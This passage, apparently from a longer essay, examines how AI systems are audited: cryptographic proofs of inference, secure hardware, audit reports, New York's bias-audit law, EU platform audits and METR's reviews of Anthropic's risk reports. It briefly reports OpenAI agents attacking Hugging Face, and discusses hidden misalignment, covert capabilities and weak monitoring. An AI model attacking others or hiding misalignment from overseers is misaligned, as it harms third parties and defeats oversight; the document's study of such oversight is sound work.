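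But secrecy also protects a company that has something to hide. In 2021, while lobbying the EU over the draft AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

### Access without copies

One compromise is to let auditors run their own analyses through an interface. The auditor writes a program, for example one that computes gradients, and sends it to the lender. The lender runs it on the real model and returns the results, so the weights never leave its servers. OpenAI offered a limited version of this when it let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 without giving them the weights. Casper and colleagues also describe a proposal in which the auditor develops tests with complete access to a mock model and mock data, then submits them to run on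 the real system.

Withholding the weights doesn't guarantee that they stay secret. Suppose the interface returns each activation and the product of that activation and the weight that follows it. If the activation is 0.5 and the product is 1.25, the weight must be 2.5. An auditor could recover much of the model this way, but sharing a small subset of the weights would probably do little harm. Because the risk depends on the request, Casper and colleagues want a process in which the company can object to a request and someone else decides whether to grant it.

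The auditor still has to trust the lender to run the program on the right model and return the true results. Private retrieval can hide which answers the auditor reads, but it doesn't show which model produced them.

Auditors can work more freely in a secure room at the company, where they can examine the whole model but can't take a copy away. Other industries are already inspected on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs over 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. If even that is too risky, an AI system could summarise the material, though the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

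The auditors in the room depend on the lender to load the same model it uses to decide real applications. They can partly check this by running applications whose real outcomes they know. People outside the room can't repeat the work, so they have to trust the auditors' findings.

Financial auditing also offers legal protections. Accounting firms train their staff in confidentiality and sign non-disclosure clauses, and their terms of engagement state what each client expects them to keep secret. In the US, registered auditors must also follow common standards and avoid conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues think that similar rules could make an AI auditor no more likely to leak secrets than the company's own employees. Employees may be the greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit from each other.

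These duties give the lender a reason to trust the auditor, but not the other way around. A broad non-disclosure clause could also stop the auditor from telling the public what a conclusion was based on.

The two sides may also struggle to find an auditor they both trust. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rightsholder who suspects that a company trained its model on copyrighted works. The rightsholder has to persuade the company to let a third party investigate, and there may be no suitable third party or no money to pay for one.

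### Committing to one model

Cryptography can reduce the need for a trusted middleman. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues argued that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated decision was fair. Experts may be unable to predict what complicated code will do, and the code doesn't show whether the organisation used it. Publishing it can also do harm, for instance by helping tax cheats avoid an audit. An organisation can instead use cryptography to commit to its rules in advance and later prove that it followed them, without revealing them.

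For the lender, this would work as follows:

1. The lender computes a short code, c = H(w, r), and publishes it. Here w is the list of the model's weights, r is a long random number, and H is a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. In practice, nobody can work out w from c, and the lender can't find a second model with the same code.
2. The lender decides applications as usual. Each applicant receives a letter with the details that the model used, x, and the decision, y.
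3. If the regulator asks about a decision, the lender produces a proof that it knows a w and an r for which H(w, r) = c and the model with weights w gives the answer y to application x.
4. The regulator runs a checking program on c, x, y and the proof. The program accepts or rejects the proof, and the regulator never sees w.

If the lender had secretly used a stricter model to refuse the woman, it could not produce a valid proof unless the committed model would also have refused her.

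The lender can also prove a claim about many decisions at once, such as the parity gap in a file of 2,000 applications. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) turn such proofs into certificates that a model with secret weights reached a stated accuracy or fairness score on a dataset.

### Checking hidden arithmetic

A property of polynomials lets the regulator check a calculation without seeing it. Suppose the committed model is the weighted sum from the earlier example, which equals 2.5 × income − debts − 3, with both amounts in thousands. The refused woman's score is 2.5 × 28 − 12 − 3 = 55. The lender writes every number in this calculation into a hidden table and commits to it. The lender then combines the rules that the numbers must satisfy into one polynomial, which is zero everywhere if the calculation is right.

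If the lender has cheated, the polynomial isn't zero everywhere, so it can be zero at no more than d points, where d is its degree. The regulator therefore picks a random point and asks for the polynomial's value there. If d is one million and the regulator chooses among 2¹²⁴ points, a false table would pass less than once in 10³¹ attempts. Many systems derive the point from a hash of the lender's commitments, so the lender can produce the proof alone but can't choose the point.

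Each value the lender reveals leaks a little information about the hidden table. A zero-knowledge system prevents this by mixing in random numbers, which hide the secret values without affecting the check.

### Proofs about training, fairness and explanations

A proof about one decision doesn't show how the model was trained. In ZkAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the lender would also commit to its file of past loans and prove that training on that file produced the committed weights. Public random numbers fix the order of the training examples, so the lender can't arrange them to its advantage. The regulator can then request any calculation on the hidden data or weights, such as the share of group B in the training file, and the lender publishes the answer with a proof.

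Proof systems calculate with whole numbers, which makes training difficult because it depends on many tiny adjustments. Rounding to the nearest whole number instead of discarding the remainder improved accuracy by up to 11% in the researchers' tests. For MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million parameters, proving one training step on a single image took 47.5 to 328.3 seconds, depending on the precision, and checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. The cheapest complete audits cost $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier.

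ZkAudit reveals the model's general design, though not its weights, and it can't detect poisoned data. If someone had added fake loan defaults by group B customers to the lender's file before the lender committed to it, all the proofs would still be valid.

Later work extends proofs of training to language models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. But these times are for a challenge of only 512 tokens (word fragments), and language models usually train on many billions of tokens.

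Fairness proofs have a similar weakness if the lender chooses the test data. The lender could pick 1,000 well-paid customers from group B and 1,000 ordinary ones from group A, and truthfully prove that its model approves both samples equally often. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) warns that fairness checks on data supplied by the provider are open to this kind of forgery.

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) addresses this problem by involving the customers. Once the lender has certified its model, the auditor receives sealed commitments to the customers' applications and the decisions they got. The auditor can later require the lender to prove that the certified model made those decisions and that they were fair. The auditor needs to check only a sample, and its size stays roughly constant as the number of decisions grows. If the lender used a different model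 for 5% of applicants, checking 100 random decisions would expose it with a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%, whether it had made ten thousand decisions or ten million. For 1% of applicants, the probability would fall to about 63%.

*FairZK*, which proved the fairness of the 47-million-parameter model mentioned earlier, instead calculates limits on unfairness from the model's parameters. This made it much faster than a method that proves individual decisions.

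A lender can also prove that it computed an explanation correctly. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this for versions of LIME, the method that builds a simple copy of the model around one application. The refused woman would receive her explanation along with a proof that the lender applied LIME to the committed model. This blocks the trick in the bouncer problem, in which the lender explains a different model from the one that refused her. However, LIME's simple copy can be inaccurate even when the lender proves that it followed the method.

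### Proofs for large language models

If the lender switches to a language model, each decision requires far more computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, which took 388.3 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still described proofs as impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters.

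Two prototypes published in November 2026 changed this. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open model with 400 billion parameters. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes a separate system for models with about 30 billion parameters.

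| System | Model size | Time to prove | Time to check | Keeps the weights secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, of which about 17 billion are active for each token | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, averaged over a batch | About 17 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds | No |

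The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so their times can't be used to rank them. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens cost 6.4 cents at public prices, but it isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. He therefore recommends it for models whose weights are already public.

Proving every answer would still take a lot of computing. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 72 to 94 times the computing needed to run the model normally. A regulator could instead request proofs for a random sample of past answers. If a provider had used a cheaper model for 5% of its answers, 59 full proofs would have a 95% chance of exposing it, and one chip could produce them in about nine minutes at FlashProve's speed.

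However, Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, the one to which the model assigns the highest probability after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of an answer, but by a looser standard. Neither setting checks the random choices that chatbots normally make between likely words, and if the provider cuts an answer short, it still passes as complete. Sable checks every token, the random choices and where the answer stops.

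Sable and FlashProve both prove the output of a whole-number copy of the model, because ordinary models calculate with decimals and can give slightly different results on different hardware. On a standard collection of text, Sable's copy and the original model agreed on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's copy differed from its original on 6.8% of tokens in one set of text and 9.4% in another. One different token can change the rest of an answer, so an honest provider may be unable to prove what it told a customer unless it serves the copy. Sable's copies predict text somewhat less well than the originals, but for two models they scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic.

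*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove the computation that customers actually receive. The provider runs its normal model, commits to a record of the calculation, and then proves that randomly chosen parts of it are correct within normal rounding error. If half of the calculation is wrong, the probability that 105 random samples all miss the errors is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a cheater who could try 2⁶⁴ times would succeed with a probability of only about 2⁻⁴¹.

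At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer, stay below that threshold and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheating is cruder, because a company that switches a customer to a cheaper model usually replaces the whole calculation. That seems right for cost-cutting, but a lender that wanted to refuse someone might need to alter only the word "approved". Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the total number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6, but it still doesn't protect against a change to a single word. The prototype took 450 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using a weaker security setting than the one in this calculation.

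The commitment also has to cover more than the weights. Suppose the lender's language model receives a hidden instruction to be strict with applicants from the northern district. A proof that the committed weights produced the refusal could be valid, because they did produce it in response to that instruction. Song therefore includes the hidden instructions, the number formats and the rule for choosing words in the commitment. The regulator would still need to find out what the instructions say, or have the lender prove that they don't mention the district.

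Finally, someone has to check the proof software. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to show that their protocol is secure. But according to Pogorelec, the developers don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so experts still need to compare the three.

### Secure hardware

A cheaper option is to run the audit on a chip that produces signed evidence of which program it ran. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what happens inside. The manufacturer gives the chip a secret signing key. When a program starts in the sealed area, the chip computes a hash of the program and signs it, and outsiders can check the signature with a key the manufacturer published. Engineers call this remote attestation.

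*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes how auditors can use this to run safety tests. In the lender's case, the lender would load its encrypted model into the sealed area, and the auditor would load 2,000 applications and a program that calculates the parity gap. The chip would then run the test and sign a statement identifying the model, the test and the result. The auditor wouldn't see the weights, and the public wouldn't have to trust the auditor's staff or computers to report the result correctly.

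The chip does little more than run the model, so this method suits systems that make many decisions quickly. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends secure hardware or random sampling for such systems. It reserves zero-knowledge proofs for audits on request, where the regulator wants evidence that depends only on cryptography and that others can recheck later.

Evidence from secure hardware depends on the manufacturer. According to Song, an attacker could steal the manufacturer's master keys, find a flaw in the chip's built-in software, or learn the chip's secrets from side channels such as power use. Someone with a stolen signing key could produce false statements that look genuine. The method also ties the provider to particular chips, and Song notes that it doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Godinot and colleagues think these requirements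 rule it out for many regulators.

The signature also identifies the program without showing that it works correctly. If the auditor's program counted some refusals as approvals, the chip would still sign the wrong gap. Someone has to read the program and confirm that its hash matches the one in the chip's statement.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof takes its inputs as given. In the earlier example, the applicant's income of 28,000 reached the model as 2,800. The lender could validly prove that its committed model refuses someone who earns 2,800, even though refusing this applicant was a mistake. She could catch the error if her letter listed the details the model used, which is a good reason to include them.

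The lender also has to commit to every model it uses, because a proof about one model gives no information about an undisclosed one. Auditors would need customers' letters, payment records or an inspection to discover an undisclosed model. Godinot and colleagues add that cryptographic audits usually require the provider's active cooperation, so a regulator needs the legal power to demand a proof and to penalise a company that doesn't produce one.

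Choosing what to prove is a matter of law and judgement. A lender can have a small parity gap and still treat similar applicants unequally, so a regulator might instead demand proof that changing only the ethnicity in any of last year's applications would not have changed the decision. The lender would then have to run the model twice on each application, which takes little compute for a credit model but a lot for a large language model.

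The refused applicant could run the checking program on her own laptop, but even if the proof was valid, she would not learn from it why the model refused her. Unless she could read the program, she would also have to rely on the experts who had examined it.

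## What audit reports tell regulators and the public

Regulators usually learn the result of an audit from the auditor's report, and the public usually learns it from a shorter version or a news story. Even an excellent audit can mislead both if the report omits what they need to interpret the result.

### What a report has to state

If the lender announces that an independent audit found no evidence of discrimination, readers can't tell from that statement whether the auditor spent a year with full access to the lender's records or two days with a spreadsheet that the lender prepared.

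A usable audit report would show readers what the auditor tested and what it did not. It might state that from March to May the auditor compared approval rates for two ethnic groups in version 4.2 of a mortgage model. The auditor had a file of 12,000 decisions, half from each group, and could query the model but not inspect it. The gap in approval rates was four percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 5.7. The auditor did not examine car loans, sex or age, and the lender withheld its reasons for using postcodes.

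That short account covers the audit's scope, access, method, findings and confidence, and what the company withheld. It also shows that the true gap could exceed the five-point limit. If the lender has since moved to version 4.3, the reader knows the findings may be out of date.

METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models, gave this kind of information when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model. METR worked under an unpaid agreement and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off. Readers can see that most of the evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few tests during ten business days of access to the model.

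Auditors find it harder to convey how confident they are in their findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much faster the company was improving its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of METR's team put progress on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

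In its main benchmark analysis, METR estimated that Anthropic had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Someone who saw only the first interval would think that Anthropic had almost certainly sped up by at least 50%, but the second range shows that a speed-up of 10% is also possible. An auditor who gives a margin of error should therefore state which sources of error it includes.

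### The authority's copy and the public's copy

Auditors often can't publish everything they saw. The EU's Digital Services Act deals with this by allowing two versions of the report. A platform must publish its audit report within three months of receiving it, but may remove confidential information and anything that would endanger security or harm users. It must then send the complete report to the European Commission and its national coordinator, with its reasons for each removal. Officials can compare the two and object if the platform has cut something merely because it was embarrassing. In Illinois, by contrast, the copy that officials receive is also redacted.

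A public version can be accurate and still leave a different impression from the private one. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

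The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A regulator watching that threshold would have wanted to know how unsure Anthropic was.

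Auditors who can't publish redacted material can still tell readers how much it matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. A one-sentence statement like this reveals no secrets, but readers have to trust METR's judgment of what was important.

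### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires yearly independent bias audits of automated tools that screen candidates for a job or promotion. Employers must post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool selects 20% of men and 17% of women, the ratio for women is 0.17/0.20 = 0.85. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though it might break others.

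When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Two groups can have similar shares above the median but very different shares near the top, so an employer that interviews only the top 5% could report a ratio close to 1 and still interview hardly anyone from one group.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents. Eighteen employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the notice for candidates.

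The students couldn't tell how many of the other 373 employers were breaking the law. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if its output is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules the rest. An employer that gives the tool's score and an interview equal weight can conclude that it is exempt, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. A missing audit could therefore mean that the employer uses no such tool, that it considers itself exempt, or that it has ignored the law.

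Nearly all the audits that the students found reported ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may have ratios that high, but the posted audits are weak evidence of it, because employers with worse results had more reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them.

In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller later reviewed how the city enforced the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints, and had received two in two years. It had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies, they found at least 17 potential cases. The city's helpline also misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools.

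Complaints were unlikely to work well here because rejected candidates who didn't receive a notice have little reason to suspect that a tool was involved. As a result, the employers that disclose least also attract the fewest complaints.

### What the EU's platform audits left out

The EU avoids part of this problem because the Commission designates the platforms that need an audit. The first reports appeared in late November 2024 and cover the Digital Services Act duty by duty.

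Several audit reports ended with a negative overall opinion. Under the Commission's audit rules, one failed duty is enough to make the whole opinion negative, so a platform with an incomplete database of advertisements would get the same overall opinion as one that ignored most of the Act. Readers have to look at the conclusions on each duty to find out what went wrong.

Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. Auditors have an understandable reason not to prejudge a formal investigation, but readers therefore learned least about some of the subjects that most worried officials. Other duties did not yet apply, because the Commission had not triggered the Act's special measures for a crisis and the detailed rules on researchers' access to platforms' internal data did not arrive until 2025.

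The duty to assess and reduce risks to society is probably the hardest to audit. An auditor can confirm that a platform wrote a risk assessment, consulted experts and adopted some measures. To confirm that the platform identified the right risks, the auditor would have to study how the platform affects elections or teenagers' mental health, and researchers don't agree on how to measure those effects.

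Vague wording in the law also makes audit conclusions easy to misread. The audit rules require companies to tell the auditor which benchmarks they use to monitor their own compliance. If the Act requires only that a platform act in a "timely" manner and the platform's own target is seven days, the auditor may end up checking whether the platform met that target. A positive conclusion would then mean that it did, but readers might easily think the auditor had judged seven days to be fast enough.

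### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger that its models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims the company did not intend. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The argument for the rating has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm.

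Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

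A headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would be accurate but would leave out the reason, which affects what a regulator should do next. If the models were safe because Anthropic had aligned them well, the finding might also apply to later models trained the same way. If they were safe because they weren't capable enough to do great harm, the finding becomes less reliable with every improvement in capability. By the time the review appeared, METR had assessed a newer model, Mythos 5.1.

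The reviewers had also read the internal version of the risk report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic didn't have to publish anything false to create the better impression. The missing examples clearly meet the definition used for material information, since they changed an expert reader's conclusion.

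METR stated the review's limits at the top. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and described their work as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the report's argument was coherent, but could not independently check its facts. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to the company's feedback, and none affected the review's conclusions.

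Anthropic deserves credit for allowing such a critical review to be published. But a company's right to veto reviews weakens every review published under it. If the company blocks the worst reviews and the evaluator can't mention them, the public will see only the ones the company was willing to accept. Evaluators therefore need at least the freedom to disclose that a company blocked a review.

Reviews can also improve a company's own reports. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, with an appendix on the differences. Readers could therefore see METR's original assessment and how much Anthropic's response had changed it.

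### Embedded auditors and the right to redact

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly. To let others verify a slowdown, he proposed that each leading company permanently embed a team of outside evaluators. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the details. The evaluators would have access like an employee's, check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

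Anthropic committed to the plan without waiting for its competitors. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun receiving this access and would publish its risk assessments. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

Embedding auditors in a company could help most with completeness. An auditor who visits once a year sees what the company has prepared, while one who works there every day might overhear a conversation about a training run that none of the documents mention. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people. He thinks a million documents would not help an auditor get any more done than having none.

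Chiodo nevertheless called Amodei's plan "extremely naive". He expects embedded auditors to get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

The two things Chiodo wants conflict, since auditors can't spend months questioning engineers without getting to know them. A company could reduce the problem by rotating the embedded auditors and giving their findings to a second team that never works on site. Each newcomer would have to learn how the company works, but rotation still seems better than keeping the auditors away from the engineers.

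Amodei also wanted Anthropic to keep the right to redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

For METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research speed, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with its researchers between 12 August and 29 October. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

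METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

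This outcome supports Edwards's objection more than Chiodo's. The right to redact didn't stop METR from publishing conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic. But outsiders can't check those conclusions, and the stated reason for withholding the evidence was about competitors. The missing evidence matters more because METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another expert could have reached a different conclusion from the same material.

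Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had argued for the opposite approach. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) accepts that readers must trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they shouldn't have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, outside scientists can tell which evaluators do good work, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. She also wants competing companies to see the evidence so they can copy each other's safety methods.

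That last aim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reason for redacting. Rivals may become safer if they learn how Anthropic monitors its agents, but learning what made its research faster may only speed them up. McCandlish's argument is therefore a reasonable case for redacting some of the evidence about speed, but a poor one for redacting evidence about safeguards. Someone outside the company should decide what falls into each category. Under the Digital Services Act, officials at least receive the full report and the reasons for the cuts. A voluntary evaluation doesn't automatically involve an authority that can make that decision.

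### Who pays, who chooses and who counts as an auditor

Under New York City's law, the Digital Services Act and the new law in Illinois, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Each law also bars auditors from having certain relationships. In New York City, an auditor isn't independent if it helped to develop or distribute the tool, or has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. Auditors who meet these requirements still hope for repeat business, as the platform auditors do.

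An evaluator that takes no fee can depend on a company in other ways. In 2026, METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR used the credits to run a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, $400,000 would cover an entire audit at the lowest assurance level.

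The credits create a weaker conflict of interest than a fee would, because METR couldn't pay salaries with them. But if an investigation needs that much computing, OpenAI could limit the next one by giving fewer credits. The choice of model is also a technical concern, because a model might overlook the same things as its close relatives. Cotra writes that METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code, so outsiders can't easily repeat the work with another company's model.

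Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators can't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Gyges still thinks METR isn't truly independent, and quotes its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant would generally have to withdraw from auditing someone they had lived with or dated. He adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, which a bank can't do to a supervisor working inside it.

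His last point seems the strongest. AI safety research is a small field, and a rule that excluded everyone with a friend at a leading company might leave few qualified evaluators. A law could instead give evaluators a right of access that the company can't withdraw, which wouldn't shrink the pool of qualified people.

Almost anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. New York City's law requires auditors to exercise objective and impartial judgement, but not to have a licence or training. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody else can audit that role's work. Few firms could meet that standard when auditing a leading AI company.

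Two California bills address who may audit AI systems. SB 813, which the legislature passed in August 2026, would give a state agency until January 2028 to start certifying organisations that can independently test leading AI models. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state, and would give people a place to report an auditor's misconduct. Enrolment alone would let a lender's customers identify its auditor and look for complaints. Certification could also assure them that someone had checked the auditor's competence, provided that the state sets demanding criteria.

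In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released on 29 September 2026, AI companies pledged to monitor risks, set up internal controls, and bring in independent external auditors or evaluators. An independent committee of each company's board would oversee the findings and the response to them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both keep the pledge with audits of very different quality.

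Avani Desai heads Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. Her objection is still fair, because an auditor with no stake in the company and an evaluator who helped design the controls under review could both appear in a press release as "independent".

### A registry, an overseer and a common fund

New York City's experience is a good argument for a public registry of audit results, which Deborah Raji and colleagues discussed in *Outsider Oversight* (2022). The students had to search 391 employers' websites and still couldn't interpret what was missing. If every large employer had to file either an audit or a signed statement explaining why it was exempt, an employer that filed nothing would visibly be breaking the law, and the city could check doubtful exemptions. The public could also see if an auditor had never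 reported a bad result.

A registry would be cheap, but it wouldn't improve careless audits. Improving them requires someone to inspect the auditors' work. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. The board registers the firms that audit listed companies, inspects samples of their work, and can fine or bar them. Listed companies and brokers pay for it through compulsory fees, so none of them can cut its budget because of an unwelcome inspection.

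A similar board for AI could read the unredacted evidence behind a report like METR's and state publicly whether it supported the conclusions. The board would need to see the auditor's working papers, which could be difficult in Illinois, where a company may restrict note-taking. It would also need agreed standards, which AI auditing still lacks.

The best evidence on how funding affects audits comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire auditors to measure their emissions. Under the usual system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true emissions were higher. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and remeasured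 a sample of their results. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool. Inspectors could also measure a chimney's emissions again and get a comparable number. Auditors of AI can do the same for a parity gap, but not yet for the risk of a catastrophe. And random assignment works only if there are plenty of competent auditors.

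Those conditions are mostly in place for lenders and employers, and a common fund with random rechecks looks like the most promising of the three remedies. Random assignment would achieve less for the most advanced models, because only a handful of organisations can evaluate them. A levy on AI companies could still pay for evaluators' computing. With such a levy, METR would not have needed credits from OpenAI to investigate the company.

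### When a narrow audit reassures too much

A narrow scope widens the expectations gap, because readers assume the auditor checked more. Desai's example is a favourable report on a developer's safety controls that leaves out major risks.

New York City requires hiring audits to cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. A tool that rejected almost everyone over 50 could therefore have excellent impact ratios. An employer using it could post the required summary on its website and truthfully advertise that the tool had passed an independent bias audit.

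Broader audits won't necessarily solve the problem, because broad claims are usually harder to check. Cotra thinks AI companies' current claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish what they find than certify that a company is safe.

The harm a narrow audit does depends largely on who reads it. A regulator with the full report can see that the auditors didn't examine the lender's car loans, and can send its own staff to look at them. The audit has still saved the regulator some work. Customers usually see only one sentence about the audit, written by the lender. They are the most likely to be misled, and a more careful report won't help them if they never open it.

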